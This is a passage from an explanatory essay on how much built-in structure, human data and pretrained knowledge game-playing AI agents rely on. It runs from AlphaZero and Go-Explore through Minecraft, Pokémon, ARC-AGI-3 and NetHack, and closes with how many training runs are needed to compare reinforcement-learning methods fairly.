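where $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for built-in knowledge and $e$ for experience. For a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero and $a$ would be close to it, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward. Theoretical results rule out an agent with no built-in algorithms or representations at all, because a learner needs some way of generalising from the examples it has seen.

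Marcus argues that AlphaGo Zero has far more than this minimum. Its programmers supplied the rules, the board, the tree search and convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board, so a shape learned in one corner is easier to recognise in another. DeepMind's earlier Atari agents were closer to a blank slate. They received the picture, the score and the possible joystick moves, but no rules or search procedure. Marcus infers that AlphaGo Zero performed better partly because of its extra structure.

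The program's own results support this for search. The 40-day version had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, while its network alone was rated 3,055. In the Elo system, a player rated $d$ points lower wins with probability $1/(1+10^{d/400})$, so the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. However, some of that gap comes from the extra computation that search performs on each move, and would exist however the program had acquired its search procedure.

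One could reply that tree search and convolution are generic tools that contain no advice about how to play Go. DeepMind had provided evidence for this a month before Marcus's paper, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). The researchers applied one program, AlphaZero, to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). They used the same algorithm, network design and settings for all three, except for the amount of random exploration, which they scaled to the typical number of legal moves. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 test games against Stockfish, a champion chess program that relied on handcrafted knowledge.

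AlphaZero also made no use of the board's symmetries, since chess and shogi lack them, but it still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40 at Go. It may have needed more practice to make up for the missing knowledge, as it played 21 million training games of Go, compared with 4.9 million for AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero's generality had limits. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes it as general learning across three games but points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. All three are two-player board games with no dice or hidden information. Marcus argues that success on such games is weak evidence about other kinds of problem, and that the program's built-in knowledge is in some ways more specialised than a person's. People are not born knowing the rules of Go or a particular board size, but they can learn a new game without being reprogrammed.

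Marcus and DeepMind agree on what the program contains but disagree about whether its generic parts count against the claim of a blank slate. Every agent has some built-in structure, so DeepMind's test of what somebody would have to replace for a new game is more useful for comparing contest entries than asking whether an agent has any. For example, tree search works unchanged in chess, but AutoAscend's rules for eating corpses are useless outside NetHack.

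General-purpose tools such as search can still give an agent a large advantage. AlphaGo Zero's search needs a simulator to work out the results of moves nobody plays, and it may examine up to 1,600 new positions for each move it plays. If MineRL's cap of 8 million steps had applied to AlphaGo Zero and counted those positions, the program could have reached it after only 5,000 moves.

### MuZero learns the rules it needs

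DeepMind's next program, MuZero, searched without being given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the simulator inside the search with three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function $h$ turns what the program has observed into a list of numbers, $s^0$, representing the current situation. Given a hypothetical action $a^k$, the function $g$ predicts the reward and the next situation, $s^k$. The function $f$ then suggests a move and estimates how well the game will go. During training, the program compares five steps of these predictions with what happened in real games. The numbers in $s^k$ do not have to describe a board, as long as they lead to accurate predictions of rewards, moves and results.

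AlphaZero's search used the game's rules to find the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero learned to search without them. It matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record for average performance on 57 Atari games.

These results count against part of Marcus's argument. He thought DeepMind was unlikely to do as well with less human knowledge, and that handling both board games and Atari would probably require more built-in machinery than either earlier system had. MuZero handled both with less knowledge of the rules than AlphaZero had.

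MuZero still relied on other built-in help. During training, the real game enforced the rules and provided the legal moves in the current position. MuZero's designers arranged the pieces on a grid for the network. In chess, they also supplied the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws. They set the search to 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. MuZero also kept tree search and convolution, so it only partly answers Marcus's objection.

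### Go-Explore and the saved games

Every board game ends in a result that a self-taught program can learn from, but a beginner at Montezuma's Revenge usually scores no points. Salimans and Chen had overcome this by starting their agent at points along a human recording. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) introduced a method that produces its own recording instead.

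Go-Explore keeps an archive of situations it has reached and groups similar ones into *cells*. It picks a cell from the archive, returns to it and then tries random actions for up to 100 steps. It adds any new cell it reaches to the archive, and stores any better route it finds to an old one. This first stage needs no neural network. In the second stage, a network learns from the best routes by Salimans and Chen's method.

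The method depends on how it divides situations into cells. In the version without domain knowledge, the program shrinks the screen to a coarse grey image and groups frames that then look the same into one cell. In the other version, a cell is defined by the character's position, room, level and keys, which small handwritten programs read from the screen. In both versions, the finished network receives only the picture.

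Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, report average scores for Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, another Atari game with very sparse rewards:

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best earlier algorithm under the same test conditions | 11,618 | 0 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore without domain knowledge | 43,791 | 6,954 |
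| Go-Explore with domain knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with domain knowledge but without saved states | 97,728 | 20,093 |

*Go-Explore* (2019) reports a score of 43,763 in Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge and 666,474 with it. In later work, giving the algorithm information about rooms and keys raised the score about 40-fold, past the human record of 1.2 million.

Such simple facts can matter this much because they determine what the program remembers. Two situations may look the same in a coarse image even though the character has a key in only one of them, and if they fall into the same cell, the archive keeps only one. In the version that scored 1.7 million, the designers also made the program favour exploring cells with more keys and cells at the edge of the explored area. A cell one level behind the furthest level had only a tenth of the usual weight.

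The version without domain knowledge still assumes that screens that look alike show similar situations. This is often true in Montezuma's Revenge, where the view stays still while the character moves around a room. In Obstacle Tower or Minecraft, turning around changes the whole picture even though the agent stays in the same place. The assumption caused problems even in Pitfall, which has identical-looking rooms in different places. Lehman and colleagues report that, without domain knowledge, their first version found 22 rooms in Pitfall but no reward.

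Critics also questioned how the program got back to its cells. It loaded a saved state of the game, as if a player could save at any moment and return instantly. Most other methods had to play from the beginning, so it was unclear whether the scores were comparable. Loading saved states let Go-Explore solve the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster than replaying its stored moves did.

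Lehman and colleagues defend this by arguing that almost any simulator can save and restore its state, and that many robots train in simulation before they operate in the real world. They argue that a program can first solve a problem under these easy conditions and then learn to cope with disturbances. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore tested their finished networks under the standard conditions for Atari, in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

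The Go-Explore researchers also built a version that never loads a saved state. Instead, it uses PPO to train a policy that can walk back to a chosen cell. It scored 97,728 in Montezuma's Revenge, about eight times the earlier record, so Go-Explore did not need saved states to beat other methods. That was still far below the 1.7 million reached with saved states, although the score was rising when training ended. The researchers tested this version only with domain knowledge, so the experiment does not show how well Go-Explore would do without both saved states and domain knowledge.

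Domain knowledge alone was not enough. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to put an object on a particular shelf and got a reward only if it succeeded. One method used the same hand-designed cells as Go-Explore and gave the robot a bonus for reaching unfamiliar ones, but it never found the reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore found solutions in a fiftieth as many frames, and the networks trained on those solutions succeeded in 99 per cent of trials.

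### Three ways to a diamond

Agents have also obtained diamonds in Minecraft with very different kinds of help. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT, 2022) used about 70,000 hours of online gameplay videos. These videos do not record which keys the player pressed, so OpenAI paid people to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their actions, and trained a network on this data to infer the actions missing from the videos. It then trained a policy to imitate the labelled videos and improved it through reinforcement learning, with rewards for items on the way to a diamond pickaxe. A KL penalty, as in Nichol's Obstacle Tower agent, discouraged the policy from forgetting what it had learned from the videos.

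DreamerV3, published in *Nature* in 2025, used no human play. It learns a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and trains its policy on sequences the model generates. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), an earlier version of the article, describes it as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human data or a curriculum that adapts to the agent's progress. The same settings worked for more than 150 tasks, so the result is unlikely to have come from tuning for Minecraft.

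However, the environment was easier than ordinary Minecraft. Crafting took a single action, whereas a human player has to open a menu and move items with the mouse. Blocks also broke faster. Normally, a player with bare hands has to hold down the attack button for about three seconds to break a log, or 60 steps at 20 steps a second. Letting go loses the progress. An agent that attacks with probability 0.9 at each step would attack for 60 steps in a row only about once in 560 attempts.

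DreamerV3 also received rewards for progress toward the diamond. *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) uses the same setup and describes a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond. It reports that DreamerV3 earned a total reward of about 9.1 after 100 million steps, so the agent usually reached most of the milestones but not the diamond.

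Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), learned only from recordings, without practising in Minecraft itself. The recordings covered 2,500 hours of play by OpenAI's paid players and included their actions and notes of events in the game. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from them and used reinforcement learning inside that model. During testing, it used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

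| | VPT | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human data | About 70,000 hours of video, plus recorded play with actions | None | 2,500 hours of recorded play with actions |
| Practice in Minecraft | 6 days on 80 graphics processors | 100 million steps | None |
| Controls | Mouse and keyboard | Simplified, with one-step crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
| Block breaking | Normal | Faster | Normal |
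| Length of a test game | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Games with a diamond | 20% | 2% | 0.7% |

*RL-GPT* (2024) reports the success rates for VPT and DreamerV3. The three rates cannot be ranked fairly because the games differed in length, controls and difficulty. VPT did best despite having the shortest games, but it had both human data and practice. Dreamer 4 had to find a diamond without ever trying an action in the real game, so even a low success rate is informative.

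At Minecraft's normal speed, DreamerV3's 100 million steps amount to about 1,400 hours of play, or 58 days. Dreamer 4 learned from 2,500 hours of human play, so avoiding human data did not require more hours. But DreamerV3 played in the easier environment, and no ablation in these comparisons measures how much play the easier controls and faster block breaking saved.

DreamerV3's claim to be first also depends on what counts as learning from scratch. WinOrGoHome's agent found diamonds in the 2021 MineRL contest using PPO, but with a lot of built-in knowledge. *RL-GPT* cites a program that found a diamond in 60 per cent of games by following human-written code, which is much better than any of the agents in the table, although the conditions may have been different.

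### People do not start from scratch either

Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, far less than an agent's 58 days of practice, but they start with knowledge the agent lacks. They have played Minecraft before, and they know from everyday life that trees are made of wood and that a pickaxe can break stone. Unity's employees likewise already knew what doors and keys were for when they first played Obstacle Tower.

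In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested how much such knowledge matters. They changed the appearance of a simple video game to hide visual cues that people normally rely on, such as the familiar look of an object, without changing the task. Players took about two minutes to finish the original game, but more than 20 when the changes made some kinds of prior knowledge useless. The researchers found that very general expectations were especially important, including that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike.

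A tenfold slowdown shows that the time a person spends on a new game is a poor measure of the experience behind their performance, but it doesn't show how much of their knowledge is learned and how much is innate. Marcus cites studies in which newborn chicks recognised faces and infants kept track of objects, and argues that AI researchers should consider building in similar abilities. An agent with random weights has to learn from the game both what an object is and what each one does.

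Prior knowledge of how things look cannot fully explain why people learn faster than agents. Even with the familiar cues hidden, Dubey and colleagues' players took minutes rather than days to finish the game. They still knew that it had a goal, that the keys controlled a character and that it was worth trying something else when they got stuck.

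## Pretrained language models as a source of human knowledge

A pretrained language model can give an agent some of the knowledge that people bring to a new game. The model is a neural network trained to predict text, including game guides, forum discussions and source code. An agent that uses one may be able to choose a suitable Pokémon to send against a rock-type opponent, or the right time for a NetHack character to pray, without having trained on recordings of either game.

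### The model and its harness

Besides facts about a game, the model contributes general skills, such as planning, following instructions and writing code, which remain useful in a game that nobody has written about. But it takes in text or images and returns text, so it can't play by itself. It needs a *harness*, a program that describes the current situation to the model, turns its reply into button presses and keeps a record of earlier events.

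In *The PokeAgent Challenge*, Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) describe the harness they built as a starting point for entrants to a Pokémon contest. At each step, it sends a central model the screen image and some facts about the player's creatures, such as their health. The model can press buttons, or name a destination and let an ordinary pathfinding program work out the route. It can also pass a decision to a sub-agent, which is another call to a language model with special instructions for battles, puzzles or getting unstuck. After about 20 turns, the harness starts deleting old game states and keeps only the model's replies and a summary of its actions.

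MineRL's strict rules would have banned several of these parts. With the pathfinder, the agent doesn't have to learn to walk around a fence, and the designers split battles into a separate module by hand.

The harness can matter as much as the model. *PokéChamp* (2025) describes an agent in which a language model judges positions for a search program that looks several moves ahead. With GPT-4o as the model, it won 84 per cent of its battles against Abyssal, a bot without a language model. PokéLLMon, which used GPT-4o in a different harness, won 40 per cent. A program that looked one step ahead without a language model won 44 per cent, so GPT-4o's knowledge of Pokémon helped little without a better harness. The model mattered too, since PokéChamp won only 56 per cent with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

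People can also put knowledge directly into the model's instructions. *TextQuests* (2025) tested models on text adventures with and without written clues. The clues raised Claude Opus 4's average progress from 26.4 to 60.5 per cent, but raised that of Grok 3 mini, a weaker model, only from 22.4 to 32.2 per cent. Extra text can also do harm. Karten and colleagues gave their Pokémon agent access to a wiki, but removed it because the agent sometimes found contradictory advice or followed tips for a different version of the game.

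### Pokémon battles

The PokéAgent Challenge ran from July to November 2025 as part of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and attracted more than 100 teams. In its battling track, agents fought each other on a copy of Pokémon Showdown, an online battle simulator. Players cannot see everything about the opposing team, both players choose their moves at the same time, and chance affects the results. The organisers held separate contests under the rules of the first and ninth generations of the Pokémon games.

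Showdown archives public battles as a spectator would see them, so the organisers inferred what each player had known at the time and reconstructed more than 4 million human recordings from the players' points of view. They also released 18 million recordings from their own agents' training, along with trained agents that teams could build on. These came from Metamon, a system that learns from stored battles by reinforcement learning, introduced in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025).

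PA-Agent, which won under the first-generation rules, started from Metamon and trained at first only on human replays. Over six rounds, the team added battles between its own models and cut the human share of the data to 10 per cent, so that poor human decisions would not limit the agent. PA-Agent beat the other finalist, 4thLesson, by 50 battles to 28.

FoulPlay, the ninth-generation winner, chose its moves by tree search instead of a trained policy. Its developer, Patrick Mariglia, wrote a fast battle simulator and a function for judging positions. FoulPlay still relied heavily on human play, guessing an opponent's hidden moves and equipment from usage statistics, teams posted online and public replays. It won its final 50–14.

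No language-model agent earned any of the 16 places in the two final tournaments. Thirteen went to teams that had extended the organisers' reinforcement-learning agents, and the other three went to teams using independent learning or search methods. However, the time limit put language models at a disadvantage. Some ran out of time and lost, while others switched to a simpler method when time was short. The organisers later added a leaderboard that gave agents almost unlimited time.

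A lack of facts about Pokémon probably wasn't the main problem. Karten and colleagues report that weaker models "panicked" after a small mistake and made further mistakes in battles they could still have won. They also compared 16 models' battle ratings with their scores on 49 standard language-model tests. No test had a rank correlation above 0.77 with the ratings, and the average strength was 0.45. Some of the best models on the standard tests did badly in battle.

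### Racing through Pokémon Emerald

In the speedrunning track, agents had to reach and defeat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald as quickly as possible. The organisers divided the route into 15 milestones. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six completed all of them, including these four:

| Place | Team | Time | Main method |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 1 | Heatz | 40:13 | Scripts by a language model, then imitation and reinforcement learning |
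| 2 | Hamburg PokéRunners | 1:14:43 | PPO with added rewards |
| 3 | Anthonys | 1:29:17 | Language model with pathfinding |
| 5 | Deepest | 2:04:29 | Language model with pathfinding and a guidebook |

Average human players took 1:22:05, and the fastest speedrunner took 18 minutes. The game kept running while an agent chose its next action, so a small network that reacts immediately had an advantage over a large model that reasons about each step. Deepest finished in 649 actions and Heatz in 1,608, but one action could include several button presses, so this comparison favours agents that plan a whole route at once.

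Junik Bae's entry, Heatz, combined most of the kinds of help used in earlier contests, but a language model produced much of that help. The model first split the route into subgoals and wrote a short test for each to check whether the agent had reached it. It then wrote a script for each subgoal and ran it in the game. If the script failed, the model read a summary of what had happened and revised the script or the subgoal.

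Once the scripts worked, Bae trained neural networks to imitate them and then improved the networks through reinforcement learning. The replay buffer began with successful scripted runs. During practice, the agent took the script's action up to 10 per cent of the time, and this share gradually fell to zero. The finished networks found shorter routes, skipped unnecessary battles and used menus faster than the scripts did.

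This is the same sequence as in Bot Bowl, where a network cloned a scripted bot and then improved on it, except that no person had to write the script. Bae's description mentions no recorded human play either. Human writing about games and programming still influenced the final policy through the language model and its scripts, and a contest rule against human demonstrations would not have prevented this. MineRL's encoding of observations and actions might have, because a script's author must be able to interpret them.

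The Hamburg team's agent used neither a language model nor recorded play, yet it finished faster than the average human. The team supplied plenty of knowledge in other ways. The agent received its exact map coordinates and a list of 38 milestones and places it had already reached. As in the Pokémon Red study, it earned extra rewards for exploration, healing and stronger creatures. The team also tried penalties, but these made the agent fall back on safe behaviour and stop making progress.

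Deepest, by contrast, did no training. Its guidebook covered where to go and which first creature to choose, and included pictures of buildings the model had to find. The team avoided giving the agent hidden map data, but the guidebook still contained much of what a beginner would have to discover.

Without a harness, the language models that the organisers tested made almost no progress. Even general coding tools such as Claude Code lost track of where they were in the game over thousands of decisions. Models have improved since then. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) reports that three models reached the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue. The fastest, Claude Opus 5, needed 160,021 game frames, about four times the human record of 40,435. Because the game and conditions were different, these results do not show how a newer model would have placed in the 2025 contest.

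### ARC-AGI-3

Pokémon guides are all over the internet, so one way to find out how much a model depends on them is to test it on games without guides. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, is a set of such games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and must work out without instructions what the controls do and how to win.

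*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how the designers tried to exclude prior knowledge from its games. The games contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as keys, or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also avoided similarities with existing video games and between the games themselves. They considered two games too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions. They published 25 games and kept hidden 110 harder ones with different rules.

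The games are still designed for players who understand objects, simple geometry, gravity and that some things pursue goals. Human players relied on general expectations of this kind in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues.

Scores depend on how many actions an agent needs compared with people seeing the game for the first time. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, it earns

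$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a small, capped bonus for beating the baseline. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, since the score counts only actions in the game.

The foundation held a preview contest in the summer of 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small neural network that used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and tried those actions. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58 per cent. Blind Squirrel, which came second with 6.71 per cent, built a map of the situations it had seen and the actions that connected them.

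When the full benchmark came out, the best language model scored 0.50 per cent. StochasticGoose's preview score was 25 times higher, but the two scores are not directly comparable. The preview had only three hidden games, and *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that agents could take up to 96,000 steps in one of them. In the official tests of language models, a run ends once the agent has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Agents that explore by trying many actions would do badly under that limit.

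### Rules on harnesses, and the scores in late 2026

ARC Prize Foundation paid researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search its record of past moves. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0 to 97.1 per cent in a variant of one game, but in another game the model scored 0.0 per cent with or without it. The foundation concluded that scores from a harness built around known games are a poor guide to performance on new ones.

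It therefore barred task-specific harnesses from its official leaderboard and ignored results on the public games, where a program that replays human moves scores 100 per cent. ARC Prize's separate *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts any harness. It lists Tycho, a system that builds and tests a working model of each game, with a score of 100 per cent on the public games in July 2026. More general additions can also help. *PRO-LONG* (2026) gave ordinary coding agents a log of their past play, which raised their scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21.0 percentage points.

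Language models struggled partly because of the games' visual format. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 per cent on the hidden games, completed every level. The text versions were approximate and the hidden games are harder, but the result suggests that weak reasoning alone didn't cause the low score.

Official scores on the hidden games stayed below 1 per cent through the spring, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* shows. They then rose sharply in September:

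| Tested in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping only its own notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, keeping its earlier reasoning | 99.9% |

ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, explains that the two September scores come from different harnesses, neither of which contains advice about the games. In the standard harness, the model retains only the notes it chooses to write. The second uses OpenAI's system for preserving the model's reasoning between moves and compressing long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, switching to the second harness raised the score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent. With it, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent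 of levels.

The 99.9 per cent result did not come from the foundation's annual prize contest, which uses a separate set of hidden games. Contest entries run under strict limits on computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

### NetHack

NetHack, unlike ARC-AGI-3, is documented in great detail. *BALROG* (2024) tested language models on six sets of games and found NetHack the hardest. It called one problem the "knowing-doing gap", in which models failed to use knowledge they had, so a model might be able to explain a danger and still walk into it.

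The benchmark measures progress by how deep the character has gone and what experience level it has reached. It converts each figure into the estimated chance that a human player who got that far would win, and uses the higher chance as the score. The best model in BALROG's first results, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.57 per cent over five games.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra won a full game of NetHack. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that it played a dwarven Valkyrie on a public server and won after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. Astra wrote its own harness, including helper programs for tedious tasks and files where it stored information for later. Kenny had expected a model to need a carefully handmade harness, but did not write any of the code.

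The model could also consult NetHack's source code, so the win does not show how much it remembered from training. AutoAscend's developers had also used the source code in 2021, but they had to turn what they found into rules themselves. Astra read the code and played the game itself, which is good evidence that language models had become much better at acting on what they knew.

One win is weak evidence of how often Astra would succeed. If the three attempts were independent, one success is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent. A Valkyrie is also one of the easiest characters to play, whereas agents in the 2021 NetHack Challenge had to play many different ones.

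Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, describe all wins by bots and AI agents so far, including Astra's, as narrow and dependent on luck and beginner-friendly characters. They count two wins by scripted bots before 2020, one of them by a bot that predicted the game's random numbers. Their company, Antithesis, sells software-testing tools, and its search program can find a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80 per cent of NetHack seeds. But searching for a path that works on a given seed is easier than playing a single game in which every mistake is final.

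### Does pretraining make "from scratch" obsolete?

An agent that uses a language model has not learned from scratch, and such agents now have some of the best results in games. A model can also supply much of the help that designers once had to provide by hand. For example, Heatz's model wrote subgoals and scripts, and Astra wrote its own harness. One might conclude that asking whether an agent learned from scratch no longer makes sense.

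Reinforcement learning still produces strong agents without a language model. Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, used PPO to train a 14-million-parameter network from scratch for 20 billion steps in Craftax, a game of crafting and dungeon fights. The network earned 71 per cent of the maximum possible reward. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a program that learned the card game Slay the Spire by playing 13.8 million games on a desktop computer. The program won 90 of 100 test games, searching about 262,000 positions before each move.

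Both projects depended on a game that a computer can play extremely quickly. A language model is more useful where practice is slow or scarce. Astra's harness for NetHack drew on decades of human experience with the game and needed only three attempts to win. The two approaches therefore suit different problems, and "from scratch" is still a useful way to distinguish them, although it describes fewer and fewer of the agents that win open contests.

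Some organisers now restrict what language-model agents can use, much as MineRL restricted hand-picked actions. In one recent contest for game-playing agents, AIcrowd's *Final Results & Winner Announcement* lists adding high-level actions and using unauthorised outside tools among the grounds for disqualification. Such rules restrict the harness but not the knowledge already in the model's weights.

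### Can new games restore it?

ARC-AGI-3 uses new games, so Astra could not have had one important kind of help, a guide to the hidden games. Its score must come from more general abilities or from practice on similar games. Its notes suggest that general abilities played a large part. Astra invented a compact notation for each game's objects and rules and used it to plan several moves ahead. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and extended it as guards and patrols appeared.

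Those abilities also come from earlier training, much of it on material people wrote. A new game therefore tests how quickly a pretrained model can learn something unfamiliar, which is close to what the benchmark's designers wanted to measure. It does not test what a network with random weights could learn.

A new kind of game also stops being new once a developer generates millions of similar games and trains a model on them, which is possible even if the test games remain secret. The ARC Prize Foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. Those benchmarks used coloured grids, with a number for each colour. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the colours although its instructions didn't mention them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the hidden games different from the public ones, which makes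 this kind of preparation harder but not impossible. OpenAI's training data for Astra is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the model was trained on similar games.

A contest that tests learning from scratch would need unfamiliar games, a ban on pretrained weights, and organisers who train each agent themselves, as MineRL's did. These rules would allow a small network like StochasticGoose but exclude GPT-6 Astra.

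## What a competition result shows about a learning method

Contest organisers can restrict what entrants build into an agent, but a leaderboard still gives only scores. To get from a score to a judgement about a learning method, people usually argue like this:

1. An agent scored S.
2. Its makers trained it with method M.
3. Therefore, M can achieve S.

The argument depends on an unstated premise that M would have scored S without the help, computing power and tuning that the agent also had. The score proves only that M can achieve S, at least once, as part of one particular system.

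Alex Nichol's 19.4 floors in Obstacle Tower could support several claims about PPO, the algorithm behind his agent, and most of them need further experiments:

| Claim | What would test it |
|---|---|
| PPO can be part of an agent that reaches 19.4 floors | The contest score is enough |
| The KL penalty raised the score | Train the same agent with the usual entropy bonus instead |
| PPO would do as well without demonstrations | Train it without the recordings or the penalty based on them |
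| Training again would produce a similar agent | Repeat the training with new random seeds |
| The method works in other games | Train the same code on other games |

*Let's Play Again* (2019) uses the term "seeded model" for a single agent trained with a particular random seed and settings. Most leaderboards rank seeded models, but a claim about a method covers every agent its training procedure might produce.

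### Two opposite errors

A competition score depends on the help and practice an agent gets as well as on its learning method. An agent trained with PPO scored 7.87 in the 2019 MineRL contest. In 2021, WinOrGoHome's PPO agent scored 645.55, with hand-picked actions, extra rewards and about 310 times as much practice. The 2021 score doesn't show that PPO can find diamonds in Minecraft without that help and practice, and because the 2019 agent trained under tight limits, its low score doesn't prove that PPO can't get much further than a crafting table.

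An ablation can show that a component has been given too much credit, but it does not always show how to divide the credit. In Nair and colleagues' experiment with three blocks, the robot succeeded 99 per cent of the time. Removing either the demonstrations or hindsight experience replay reduced its success rate to zero. Because both were necessary, no particular share of the success can be attributed to demonstrations.

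Ablations can also make useful help look worthless. Suppose an Obstacle Tower agent has both recordings of the box puzzle and a bonus for putting the box in place, and either is enough for it to learn the puzzle. Removing either one alone would not lower the agent's score, but removing both would leave it stuck on floor 10. To detect this, researchers have to test combinations. Six kinds of help have 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 combinations, and training five times on each would take 320 runs, far more than most contest teams can do.

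The opposite error, concluding from failed runs that a method cannot work, is harder to correct because no experiment can try every budget and setting. Even in a single setting, a few failures prove little. If five independent runs all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, because a method with that rate would fail five times in a row about one time in 20.

A single setting can also decide the result. *CRAX* (2026) compares algorithms that must earn rewards while limiting unsafe behaviour. On one task, three algorithms that use PPO's update rule scored between 25 and 34, below another algorithm, FOCOPS. PPO's clip setting limits how far each update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised all three scores to about 81, above FOCOPS.

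A failure is more informative if the same code succeeds once the researchers add a particular kind of help, because a programming error is then an unlikely explanation. They should also tune the version without help separately, since settings that suit an agent with demonstrations may not suit one that has to explore. The evidence is stronger still if a known obstacle explains the failure. In the deep-sea test with 20 steps, random play finds the reward about once in a million episodes, so a method that explores at random will almost certainly fail within a few thousand episodes. That conclusion applies only to that budget and that way of exploring.

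### How many training runs are enough?

Agents trained with identical code can turn out very differently because they start from different random weights and have different luck early in training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) drew attention to this problem. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts the earlier paper's most surprising result, in which researchers ran one algorithm ten times with the same settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. All the papers the researchers reviewed had used five runs or fewer.

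The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference that researchers want to detect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the true difference between two methods is $\Delta$, each method needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs. For a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the $z$ terms are 1.96 and 0.84, so $n \approx 15.7\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with the reinforcement learning of language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. At that level, a 5-point improvement needs 16 runs per method, a 3-point improvement needs 44 and a 2-point improvement needs 99.

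Small samples are especially misleading when a run either solves the task or fails completely. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) describes a system in which a language model invents learning algorithms. One algorithm solved the MountainCar task in eight runs out of ten and averaged −144.9, where −200 is complete failure. An earlier three-run test included two failures and averaged −178.6. If the true success rate is 80 per cent, a three-run test will include at least two failures about one time in ten.

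In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues examined how much such luck had affected published comparisons. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark in which an agent gets only two to three hours of practice on each of 26 games. Most published Atari 100k results came from three or five runs. The researchers ran five well-known algorithms 100 times each, then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

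The median score across games, the usual summary, needed 50 to 100 runs to be reliable and was biased when there were few runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the median with 100 by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 lead over a competitor.

Some apparent progress came from changes in scoring. An algorithm called CURL appeared to beat an older one, DER, because CURL's published score was the highest reached during training instead of the score at the end. When DER was also scored by its highest point, it did far better than CURL's published result. The 23.6 floors reported for PyTorchRL's Obstacle Tower agent were also the highest score reached during training.

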